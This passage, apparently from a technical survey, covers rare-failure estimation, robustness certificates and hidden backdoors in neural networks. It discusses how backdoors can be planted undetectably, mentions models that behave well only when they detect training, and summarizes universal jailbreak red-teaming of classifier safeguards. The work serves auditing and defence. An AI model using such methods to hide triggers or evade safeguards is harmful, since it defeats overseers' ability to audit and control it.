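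Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, prove that counting a network's violations is #P-complete. Their proof needs a translation from 3SAT in which each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violating input, and the translation they take from the 2017 Reluplex paper lacks this property because of the faulty gadget described earlier. The theorem still holds, because the proof can use the network M from Wurm's preprint instead. If the grid contains only 0 and 1, the inputs that violate "M ≤ m − ½" are exactly the satisfying assignments. For (a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c), six of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so the violation rate is 75%.

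Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for a #P-complete problem can decide every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. So in the worst case, computing an exact failure probability is at least as hard as deciding any claim with a fixed number of quantifier alternations. Deciding whether the probability is at most ε is no easier, because binary search over ε would find the exact probability.

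The exact algorithm that Marzari and colleagues propose uses a verifier to check whether a region contains a violation and whether it contains an acceptable input. If it contains both, the algorithm cuts the region in half and repeats. On networks with two inputs and 64 ReLUs, this took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

Random sampling can estimate the fraction of inputs that violate the property to within a fixed *absolute* error, such as one percentage point. Estimating it to within a fixed *relative* error, such as 10% of the true value, is NP-hard, because it requires distinguishing no violations from one. As far as anyone knows, this is still much easier than exact counting, since a randomised polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can do it.

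Marzari and colleagues' approximate method, CountingProVe, uses a verifier in a similar role:

1. Cut the region in two, placing the cut so that each half holds about half of the violations found by sampling.
2. Toss a coin and keep one half.
3. Repeat until the exact counter can finish what remains within a fraction of a second.
4. Double the count once for every cut, then divide it by the number of inputs in the original region.

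After s cuts, each violation is still in the region with probability 2^(−s), so the doubling makes the estimate right on average wherever the cuts fall. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds 2^β times its average with probability at most 2^(−β). Dividing the estimate by 2^β therefore gives a lower bound that is too high with at most that probability, and the smallest of t independent runs is too high with probability at most 2^(−βt). With the paper's settings, β = 0.02 and t = 350, this limit is 2^(−7), or 0.8%. Running the method on the acceptable inputs gives an upper bound in the same way. Both bounds are right with probability at least 98.4%, slightly below the 99% the paper states for the interval.

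For one aircraft collision-avoidance network, the method placed the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22% after four hours. Random sampling would have been much faster here. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average, about 12,000 random inputs give an interval three percentage points wide with 99% confidence, and a network of this size processes them in a moment. Counting with a verifier becomes worthwhile when violations are too rare for random sampling to find.

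### What passing tests can show

If a system's failure probability under D is greater than ε, the probability that n independent tests from D all pass is below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Since e^(−εn) equals 0.05 when εn = ln 20, or about 3, n tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/n. A bound of 1% takes about 300 tests, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million. A single failure among the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

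The 95% describes the test procedure, which passes a system with a failure rate above ε at most 5% of the time. Testing new versions after a failure weakens this guarantee. If a developer tests twenty versions that each have a failure rate slightly above ε, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%.

This evidence has a large practical advantage over a proof, because the bound doesn't depend on the system's size or design, and the tester only needs to run the system and recognise a failure. A regulator with access only to a public interface could repeat the procedure with its own tests drawn from D, provided the developer had not seen them.

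Heavily used systems need very small bounds on the probability of failure. At a failure rate of one in a million, a billion uses produce about a thousand failures. To show that the expected number of failures over a deployment is below one, a developer needs to run about three times as many tests as there will be uses, with no failures.

The bound 3/n still leaves room for a very rare failure. Consider a network that adds a narrow spike to N:

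N′(x1, x2) = N(x1, x2) + 10·ReLU(1 − 1,000,000·(|x1 − 0.2| + |x2 − 0.3|)).

The modified network outputs 10.1 at (0.2, 0.3), but it equals N outside a region that makes up 8 trillionths of the input square. The probability that any of three million random tests lands in that region is 0.000024, so a tester would almost certainly conclude that the output never exceeds 0.5. A program that reads the weights can detect the extra nodes, which don't affect the outputs outside the region.

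A tester who chooses inputs cleverly faces the same limit. If the inputs are divided into 1/ε regions of equal probability and the system fails throughout one region chosen at random, n queries reach at most n regions and find the bad one with probability at most nε. Any method that uses only outputs and no assumption about where failures lie therefore needs at least 0.95/ε queries to catch every such system with 95% probability. Methods that estimate a one-in-a-billion risk from a few thousand runs must use other information, usually an assumption about the system or access to its internals.

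### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Multilevel splitting assumes that less serious outputs can guide the search for failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces the method to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951 and describes its use on autonomous-driving policies. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues brought it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018).

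Take the event N ≥ 0.4995, which has probability one in a million. Each threshold in this table is ten times less likely than the one before:

| Threshold t | 0.342 | 0.450 | 0.484 | 0.495 | 0.4984 | 0.4995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that N ≥ t | 10^−1 | 10^−2 | 10^−3 | 10^−4 | 10^−5 | 10^−6 |

The algorithm draws 10,000 random pairs and keeps the tenth with the largest outputs. The smallest of these outputs becomes the first threshold. The algorithm copies these pairs until there are 10,000 again, then moves each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take the output below the threshold. The copies spread out over the region above the threshold, and the algorithm again keeps the top tenth. After six rounds, it multiplies the six fractions, each about one tenth, to get a probability estimate of about one in a million.

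If the points were independent, the typical error in this example would be about 7%. Webb and colleagues moved each of 10,000 points 1,000 times per round, which takes about 60 million runs over six rounds. Random sampling would need about 185 million runs for the same accuracy. For an event of probability one in a trillion, splitting needs twelve rounds and 120 million runs, while random sampling needs roughly 90 trillion runs.

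Webb and colleagues tested the method on 500 claims about a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already found 172 of the claims false and 328 true. Splitting found violations of all the false claims and none of the true ones, in around three seconds per claim. Random sampling, with ten billion samples per claim, took about three minutes per claim and missed violations of eight false claims. The method also ran on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where its estimates agreed with random sampling.

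That agreement can be checked only for events common enough to sample. In another experiment, Webb and colleagues let the estimates go as low as e^(−250), about 10^(−109), which no one could confirm by sampling. They prove nothing about the error after a finite number of steps. Because the method must stop even when there are no violations, it reports zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen floor.

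The spike in N′ shows how such a zero can mislead. To find outputs above 0.5, the algorithm moves its points towards the corners (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), where the output is highest apart from the spike. The spike lies among pairs with outputs near 0.1, which the algorithm discards in the first round. The outputs of its points would then approach 0.5 from below without reaching it, and the algorithm would report zero.

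### Rare outputs of language models

Importance sampling estimates the failure probability under D by drawing inputs from a different distribution q, in which failures are common. Each failure x gets weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) and q(x) are its probabilities under D and q. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of draws.

For N ≥ 0.4995, let q choose uniformly from two squares with sides of 0.0005, one in each of the two corners. Half of the draws are then failures, each with weight 0.000002, so the average is one in a million. A hundred draws are enough for a typical error of 10%. But if q covers only one of the corners, the estimate is half the true value, and nothing in the draws reveals the mistake. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls the general problem under-coverage. If q gives the second corner a very small probability instead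 of none, the estimate is usually too low, but occasionally one draw with a very large weight makes it far too high.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for estimating the probability that a particular token (a word or piece of a word) receives the highest score as the next token after a random prompt. They tested the methods on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. Each of the eight prompt distributions chose tokens independently, for instance from Python code or English words. They used 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured the reference probabilities with 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random prompts, and allowed each method only 2^16 (65,536) runs.

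The importance sampling methods use the model's gradients to find prompts that favour the target. *Activation extrapolation* instead splits the model's last internal vector into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so that every first part can be combined with every second part. The 65,536 runs then give about 4.3 billion artificial samples, without any search for a failing prompt. Both approaches did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

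Wu and Hilton also describe a case where searching for failures is hopeless. If a model outputs a 256-bit cryptographic hash (SHA-256) of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. But treating the hash as random gives a sensible estimate of that output's probability, 2^(−256). Estimating a probability can therefore be easier than finding an example, but the estimate relies on assuming that the function has no hidden structure that favours the chosen output.

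The ranking of the methods depends on how they are scored. Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined for estimates of zero, which were common, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the reference probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a developer who needs the estimates wouldn't have those probabilities. They removed the adjustment, introduced a score that stays finite at zero, and applied multilevel splitting to the models' internal vectors. Splitting was generally more accurate with equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, but activation extrapolation scored better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

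For a safety claim, a method that overestimates the probability is preferable, but the errors in this experiment were large in both directions. Across target tokens, each method's errors had a spread of between 0.6 and 3.1 powers of ten. The reference values are also noisy. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion prompts contain about four hits, which gives a standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as diagnostic evidence and say that the estimates certify nothing.

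Real models also choose their answers at random, so a fixed prompt has its own failure probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), by Angell and colleagues, estimates it with importance sampling. They change a model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, draw 1,000 answers per prompt from the altered model, and weight them by how likely the original model was to give them. The estimates had much lower errors than ordinary sampling, and the advantage grew as harmful answers became rarer. *Iterative Unalignment* alters the model's weights for the same purpose. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) keeps the original model and uses a method similar to splitting, drawing more of its samples from partial answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event.

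### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

A developer who has tested a thousand prompts may want to know how a model would respond to the worst of a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and extrapolates from the highest values among the tested prompts. Many small values can add up to a serious risk. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

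Define Q(n) so that one prompt in n has an elicitation probability of at least Q(n). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large n and many distributions, −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor whenever n grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 reaches 10^−6 and one in 1,000 reaches 10^−4. Then −log₁₀ Q(n) has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, so the forecast is 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, for one prompt in 10,000 and 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%, for one in 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit this relation to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

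Researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer to each prompt. They used tests on 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

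In these experiments, test and deployment differed only in the number of prompts, by at most a factor of about a thousand. The extrapolation also works only if the worst prompts are extreme versions of the ones in the test set. If one prompt in a million contains a special phrase that completely changes the model's behaviour, the ten highest values among 1,000 ordinary prompts do not reflect the phrase's effect.

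### Probability over noise and probability over inputs

A claim can combine "every" with a probability, and the order matters as it did for ∀ and ∃. Here are three versions of robustness for the classifier that labels a pair "far apart" when N ≥ 0.25:

| Claim | Form | Who or what chooses the change |
|---|---|---|
| Every input, probably | ∀x: P over noise [same label] ≥ 1 − ε | chance |
| Most inputs, every change | P over x [∀ changes: same label] ≥ 1 − ε | an adversary |
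| Most inputs, probably | P over x and noise [same label] ≥ 1 − ε | chance |

Suppose each coordinate can change by up to 0.02, even if this moves the input outside the square. An adversary can flip the label of any pair with an output from 0.21 up to 0.29, which is 16% of all pairs. Uniform random changes flip the label only 2.7% of the time, averaged over all pairs. The third claim therefore holds for ε = 0.03, while the second needs ε to be at least 0.16. The first fails for every ε below one half, because the pair (0.25, 0) is on the boundary and random noise changes its label half the time.

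A tester can check the second claim by drawing inputs at random and running a verifier on each, so the only uncertainty comes from the choice of inputs. For example, α,β-CROWN verified an image classifier on 66.04% of 10,000 test images. By Hoeffding's inequality, we can be 95% confident that the classifier is correct and robust on at least 64.8% of images from the same source. The first claim is harder to test because a tester can estimate the effect of noise at only one x at a time and cannot cover the rest. That would change if the result at one input also limited what could happen at nearby inputs.

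### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how to get such a limit by changing the classifier. Take any classifier f, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input coordinate. The *smoothed classifier* g gives x the label that f gives most often to these noisy copies of x. If f gives the label A with probability p greater than one half, then g gives A to every input within Euclidean distance

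R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse.

To derive this, let an adversary move x by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. All that is known about f is that the inputs it labels A have probability p under the original cloud. The worst case is the set with that probability that loses the most when the cloud moves. The ratio between the new density and the old one at a point z is

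exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − |δ|²/(2σ²)),

which increases in the direction of δ. So the worst set contains the points furthest back in that direction, up to a total probability of p. This set is a half-space, bounded by a flat surface at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. After the move the surface is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − |δ| ahead of the centre of the cloud, and the set has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ). This stays above one half exactly when |δ| < σΦ⁻¹(p). The label A therefore keeps its majority, whatever f does elsewhere.

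For the example classifier at (0.4, 0.1) with σ = 0.05, the noisy difference x1 − x2 has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.0707. It is at least 0.25 with probability p = Φ(0.707) = 0.76, so the radius is 0.05 × 0.707 = 0.035. This equals the Euclidean distance from (0.4, 0.1) to the original classifier's boundary, because a straight boundary is the worst case that the radius formula allows for.

In practice, p must be estimated by testing. If f labels 760 of 1,000 noisy copies "far apart", then p is at least 0.712 with 99% confidence, and the certified radius falls to 0.028. The test uses only the outputs of f, yet it supports a claim about every input in a disc. This doesn't contradict the limit on black-box testing, because the claim is about g, not f. The spike in N′ is still a failure of the network, but so little of the noise falls in it that it could change at most about one vote in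 eight billion.

Certifying a large radius takes many noisy copies. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, p is only known to be above 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Doubling that radius at the same σ would take hundreds of trillions of copies. A larger σ can extend the radius without more copies, but f must then recognise noisier inputs. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels within distance 0.5 for 49% of test images, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, alters each one by only about a third of one step out of 255.

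The deployed system has to estimate the majority label too, by drawing fresh noise for each input, so it has a small chance of returning the wrong label or must sometimes abstain. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can predict the noise.

### Certificates for language models

Gaussian noise doesn't apply directly to text, because there is no word halfway between two words. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues proposed a different procedure, called erase-and-check. It removes up to a fixed number of tokens from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If the filter flags a harmful request without a suffix, the procedure also flags that request with any suffix up to the fixed length, because one of the shortened versions is the original request. This guarantee is proved for every such suffix, but how often the filter recognises harmful requests has to be estimated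 by sampling, so the combined claim has the form "most requests, every suffix". The procedure also flags a harmless prompt if the filter wrongly flags any of its shortened versions.

Other certificates for language models apply the test bound to a carefully described D. LLMCert-B (Chaudhary et al., 2025) bounds the probability of biased answers to prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, when text drawn from a stated distribution is placed before the prompts. The bound is rigorous for that distribution but does not cover other text.

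Verifiers for smaller networks have a similar option. Kaulen and colleagues describe a mode of the tool NNV that uses conformal prediction. This method runs the network on a sample of inputs and builds a region that contains a new output with a stated probability. It scales to larger networks than NNV's exact methods. A "holds" answer reached this way is evidence about most inputs, but the competition's question is about all of them.

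### When the inputs don't come from D

The main objection to every probabilistic claim is that inputs in deployment may not follow D. Users change their habits, and an attacker who has found one failing input can send it repeatedly. Under the uniform distribution, N exceeds 0.45 for 1% of pairs, but an attacker who sends only (0.5, 0) always succeeds.

If no input is more than K times as likely in deployment as under D, the failure probability in deployment is at most Kε, because each failing input contributes at most K times as much as before. Suppose deployment produces only pairs with x1 ≥ 0.4 and x2 ≤ 0.1, still uniformly distributed. These pairs make up a twenty-fifth of the square, so K = 25 and the bound is 25%, while the true rate is 12.5%. The bound is useful when someone can justify a value of K, but no finite K covers the attacker who always sends one pair.

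Webb and colleagues accept the objection for systems that face an effective adversary, where they say the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more. They defend probabilities for failures that arise by chance, and for networks where the universal claim is infeasible to prove or plainly false.

Wu and Hilton reply by choosing a much wider D. If D gives at least a tiny probability to every input that could occur in deployment, then a failure probability below the smallest of these values rules out every failure. On a finite set of inputs, the relaxed claim then becomes the original one. They suggest this as a test for a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being trained. But these probabilities can be too small to estimate by sampling. A uniform D over 100-token prompts from the 48,262-token vocabulary in their experiments gives each prompt a probability of about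 10^−468. Activation extrapolation could produce estimates this small, but it is fitted to ordinary runs and would miss any part of the model that stays inactive in all of them.

Another reply is to include the attacker's prompts in D. Jones and colleagues did this in effect by having a language model write their harmful prompts, so their claim concerns attackers who write prompts that way. They acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model's answers, and suggest repeating the forecasts during deployment on the prompts users actually send. This would catch a gradual change in behaviour, but an attacker's first successful prompt could arrive before the forecast changes.

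For a system with a known attack surface, "most inputs, every change" often fits best, because it uses a probability for what chance decides and "every" for what the attacker decides. For example, a road camera sees signs that no attacker chose, but an attacker may add a sticker to any of them. With a public chatbot, the attacker can write the whole prompt, and only the random choice of the answer is left to chance. The matching claim is therefore "every prompt, probably", which sampling can check for one prompt at a time.

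## One pattern that works on every input: backdoors and universal attacks

The attackers in the previous sections could choose a new change for each input, but other attacks reuse a single change. A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that someone plants in a network by tampering with its training data or editing its weights. The network behaves normally unless an input contains a particular pattern, the *trigger*, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. For example, an image classifier might label every photograph with a white square in one corner as a speed-limit sign.

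A model has a backdoor if there is a trigger such that every input carrying it gets the target label, which is an ∃∀ claim. The safety claim is the negation, a ∀∃ claim that for every possible trigger, some input carrying it gets a different label. An auditor can expose a backdoor by finding one such trigger, but ruling out backdoors requires showing that every possible trigger fails on some input.

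### The complexity of finding a trigger

Wurm turns this into a decision problem. An instance consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a target label, a *patch* (the input coordinates that the trigger overwrites) and a finite *alphabet* of values the trigger may use. The task is to decide whether some way of filling the patch makes the network assign the target label to every allowed input. Wurm proves that this problem is Σ2P-complete for ReLU networks.

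Deciding whether a backdoor trigger exists is in Σ2P because a trigger from a finite alphabet is a short string, which a nondeterministic algorithm can guess. Once the trigger is fixed, checking that every input carrying it gets the target label is in coNP, because that is a universal claim.

For hardness, Wurm starts from the standard complete problem, whether ∃u ∀v ψ(u, v) is true. It stays complete if ψ joins its clauses by "or" and the three literals in each clause by "and". The negation of ψ is then a 3SAT formula φ with some number m of clauses, and u makes ψ true for every v exactly when no v satisfies φ(u, v). The translation reuses the network M, which counts satisfied clauses:

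1. Give M one input for each variable in u and v, and add a second output with the constant value m − ½.
2. Let the patch be the inputs for u, the alphabet {0, 1}, and the target the label of the constant output. The other inputs may be any real numbers.
3. Suppose some u leaves φ unsatisfiable. Write that u into the patch. Rounding the other inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers M below its original value, and it leaves the patch alone, so M is at most m − 1 everywhere. The constant always wins, and u is a trigger.
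4. Suppose instead that u leaves φ satisfiable. Set the other inputs to a satisfying v. Then M = m, the constant loses, and u is not a trigger.

Let φ = (u ∨ v ∨ v) ∧ (u ∨ ¬v ∨ ¬v). With u = 0, satisfying both clauses would require both v and ¬v, so M never exceeds 1. This is below the constant 1.5, so 0 is a trigger. With u = 1, both clauses are satisfied and M is 2 for every v, so 1 is not a trigger.

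The theorem limits what an auditor can do with a robustness verifier. If a polynomial-time algorithm could decide the trigger problem by calling such a verifier, which answers coNP questions, then every Σ2P problem would have an algorithm of this kind. So would every Π2P problem, because reversing the algorithm's final answer solves the complementary problem. The two classes would then be equal, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Wurm's claim that backdoor detection is "provably harder" than robustness certification therefore depends on the unproved conjecture that the hierarchy does not collapse.

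The result also applies only when the patch size grows. A 3×3 patch of black and white pixels at a known position has only 512 possible triggers, so an auditor can run the verifier once for each. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, the same patch has about 4.7 × 10^21 possible triggers.

### Finite and real-valued triggers

In the example network N(x1, x2) = |x1 − x2|, let x1 be the patch and x2 the rest of the input. A trigger is a value of x1 that keeps N at most 0.3 for every x2 between 0 and 0.5. If x1 can be any real number, 0.25 is a trigger because it keeps the output at or below 0.25. If x1 can only be 0 or 0.5, there is no trigger, because x2 can take the opposite value and make the output 0.5. If x1 can take the finer set of values that are multiples of 0.1, both 0.2 and 0.3 are triggers.

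The hardness proof fails for real-valued triggers for a similar reason. An attacker can set an input of M to ½ instead of choosing a truth value. For example, every assignment satisfies (u ∨ ¬u ∨ u) ∧ (v ∨ ¬v ∨ v), so neither 0 nor 1 is a trigger for u. But u = ½ reduces the first clause to 0, so M is at most 1 for every v and never reaches the threshold of 1.5. (Wurm's own example has only the first clause, so the patch covers the whole input.) The real-valued problem is still in Σ2P, but whether it is Σ2P-complete is open.

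Wurm suggests that this gap could explain why tools such as Neural Cleanse sometimes report patterns that nobody planted. These tools search for triggers with gradients, which requires treating the patch as continuous, and he hypothesizes that the search settles on in-between values that no usable trigger can take. He offers no experiment, but one could test this by rounding the reported pattern to permitted values and running the network on inputs that carry it.

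The hypothesis looks weak for ordinary images. With 256 brightness levels, the closest value above ½ is 128/255. In the two-clause example, this gives the first clause a value of only 0.008, so the trigger still works after rounding. The hypothesis fits coarse alphabets such as text better, because a point between two words corresponds to no word. Some unplanted patterns may also be real triggers that arose during ordinary training.

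### Verifying that there is no trigger

Real triggers rarely work on every input. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) therefore defines a trigger's success rate as the share of test images that it makes the network classify as the target label. The paper's verifier tries to show that no trigger of a given shape, at any position, reaches a chosen success rate.

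If the inner quantifier is sampled, for example by taking five particular images, a short loop over the images replaces the ∀. The claim "some trigger works on all five" then has a single ∃ block. Its negation, that no such trigger exists, is an ordinary universal claim about the trigger's pixels, and linear bounds can often prove it.

A statistical test then extends the result to other images. A trigger that succeeds on 90% of images succeeds on all of five random ones with probability 0.9^5, or about 59%. If such a trigger exists, at most 41% of random sets of five can have no trigger that works on all five images. The method draws sets of five and tries to prove that each has no such common trigger. If the proved share is clearly above 41%, the method concludes that no trigger reaches 90%. For a network with three hidden layers of ten nodes, this took between 95 and 188 sets, depending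 on the target label. The minimum under the test's settings is 95, so the verifier must have proved every set for the label that needed only 95.

They tested 3×3 triggers on networks that read handwritten digits:

| Question | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does one trigger work on all of 100 chosen images? | 51, trained on clean data | proved that none does in 455 of 510 cases |
| Does one trigger reach a 90% success rate? | 6, trained on clean data | strong statistical evidence against it in at least 39 of 60 cases |
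| Can the method recover a planted trigger? | 45, trained on poisoned data | recovered in all 33 networks where the poisoning had worked |

None of the 455 proofs rules out a trigger that works on 99 of the 100 images. In the recovery test, Pham and Sun kept only images on which the planted trigger was known to work, information a real auditor would not have. The second experiment took about half an hour for the smallest ReLU network, while the larger network with tanh activations reached the ten-hour limit.

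In one network trained on clean data, the method found two triggers with success rates of at least 80%. An attacker could use such triggers just as easily as planted ones, but an audit that looks only for signs of tampering could miss them. The method covers patterns that are the same for every image. Pham and Sun exclude triggers that vary freely with the input, because ruling those out would also require proving ordinary local robustness.

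### Backdoors designed to escape detection

Wurm's theorem concerns the hardest networks an auditor might face. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether a company that trains a model for a customer can hide a backdoor in it. They call a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

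| Result | What the auditor can see | Auditor's computing power | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | answers to queries | polynomial time | any classifier |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | all weights and the training data | polynomial time | two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | all weights | unlimited | deep networks with a frozen random first layer and other restrictions |

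The black-box result assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The white-box results assume that certain lattice problems are hard, or that a problem about hidden cliques in graphs is hard. In the white-box case, the dishonest trainer uses the prescribed procedure and data and tampers only with the random numbers.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as a way for the trainer to turn any input into a nearby one with a different label, which is a ∀∃ property. The backdoor in one of its white-box constructions has the stronger ∃∀ form, because a single secret vector works for every input. This backdoor is easier to copy, since anyone who sees one input before and after the change can reuse the vector. In the black-box construction, the change depends on the input, and seeing examples doesn't help anyone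 make new changed inputs.

Wurm's theorem and the cryptographic results don't imply each other. A Σ2P-complete problem can be easy on every network that anyone trains. The cryptographic results show that detection fails on the typical output of particular training methods, but only under stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example can be indistinguishable from a robust one to any efficient test. They call this a significant obstacle to certifying robustness. Sound certificates remain valid, because a proof that the label is constant within ε of an input also rules out backdoored versions within that distance, whoever trained the network. But an efficient verifier that often proved honest networks robust would distinguish them from backdoored ones, for which no such proof exists. So for the training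 methods covered, efficient verifiers must almost always fail to prove robustness even for honest networks, at any radius large enough to contain the backdoor's changes.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, allow the auditor unlimited computing power. Their backdoor is a secret vector that the trainer can add to any input with almost no effect on the output, so the network's later layers receive nearly the same values for two very different inputs. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, an auditor trying to tell whether a network is backdoored has an advantage over guessing of at most √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. Unlimited computing power doesn't help because honestly trained networks almost always have such vectors too. The claim "some vector works for every input" is therefore true of both networks, which differ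 in whether anyone knows the vector. Finding one without inside knowledge is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that an efficient attacker without the secret vector can find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the 2022 lattice-based construction provides.

An auditor can check the training process instead of the finished network. The customer could supply the random numbers and require a proof that the trainer used them. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this takes a lot of resources and doesn't help a customer who also relies on the trainer to design the model. Randomized smoothing doesn't require detecting the backdoor, but it only protects against changes smaller than its certified radius. Further training by the customer may not help, since Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that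 gradient descent never changes it.

A backdoor that enters only through the labels of poisoned training data is harder to hide. Kaneko (2026) observes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a training procedure that installs a trigger rule from labelled examples is also an efficient way to learn that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the procedure and recover the rule. The argument doesn't cover backdoors planted through the weights or the random numbers, so it doesn't conflict with the cryptographic results. The main practical limit is that the defender needs representative examples of triggered inputs, and may be unable to obtain them without having seen the backdoor fire.

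### Universal perturbations and universal vulnerability

A *universal perturbation* is one small change that alters a classifier's label on most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described such changes for image classifiers in 2017. Unlike a backdoor, a universal perturbation doesn't require the attacker to tamper with the model, and it is usually designed to cause any wrong label instead of a particular one. The claim that one exists has the form "there is a change that works on most inputs", where a proportion replaces the inner ∀.

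Swapping the quantifiers gives *universal vulnerability*, the first section's example of a claim in Π2P: for every input, some small change alters its label. Suppose each coordinate of an input to the example classifier, whose label changes at N = 0.25, may change by up to 0.13, even if this moves the pair outside the input square. The difference x1 − x2 can then shift by up to 0.26 in either direction, which is enough to change the label of every pair. But no single shift changes every label, because it would have to move equal pairs at least 0.25 apart, and pairs already far apart in that direction would stay far apart and keep their label. Raising x1 by 0.13 and lowering x2 by 0.13 changes about 52% of labels.

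If every sampled input in an evaluation has an adversarial example, that suggests universal vulnerability but doesn't prove it. A proof of local robustness at a single input disproves universal vulnerability, and the earlier proof for (0.4, 0.1) does so for changes of up to 0.02.

### Universal jailbreaks and red teaming

A *jailbreak* gets a language model to answer a request that its safeguards should block. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls a jailbreak universal if it overrides safeguards across a range of categories of harmful requests. The defect again has the form "there is a technique that works on all, or most, of these requests".

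The ∃∀ claim that one technique works on every request means little unless "technique" has a restricted meaning. If a technique could be any rule that picks a new prompt for each request, the rule could list a successful prompt for every request, and the claim would then be equivalent to "every request has some prompt that works". A universal jailbreak is more dangerous than a collection of separate ones because it takes little extra work to apply to a new request.

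Evaluators usually work with a short, fixed list of target requests, so anyone with access to the model can check the inner quantifier for a proposed universal jailbreak by trying it on each request, several times because answers vary. The outer quantifier is harder, because showing that no universal jailbreak exists would require covering every technique, including ones nobody has thought of.

In *red teaming*, testers search part of that space by trying to break a system. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Testers spent more than an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak that drew answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on most of the target questions. They found some vulnerabilities, and the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

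Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate per hour. Finding none in 3,000 hours shows with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about one per 1,000 hours. If outside attackers of similar skill spend 10,000 hours, they could still find up to about ten on average, and one may be enough for others to bypass the safeguards if its finder shares it. The bound doesn't apply to more skilled attackers or to techniques invented later. *Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges both limits.

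The bound also covers only the version that people tested. Anthropic's improved classifiers refused far fewer harmless requests and blocked more attacks, but this comparison replayed a sample of queries that red-teamers had written against the earlier system. It therefore can't show how the new system would fare against people adapting to it. For the next system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) credits AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI with red teaming "various versions", alongside Anthropic's own programme. Results from several versions can't simply be added together, because a change that blocks one technique may make another work.

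Government testing has been less reassuring. UK AISI's team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Experts now need more time to find them for some models and request categories. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) puts the increase at roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that protection varies between companies.

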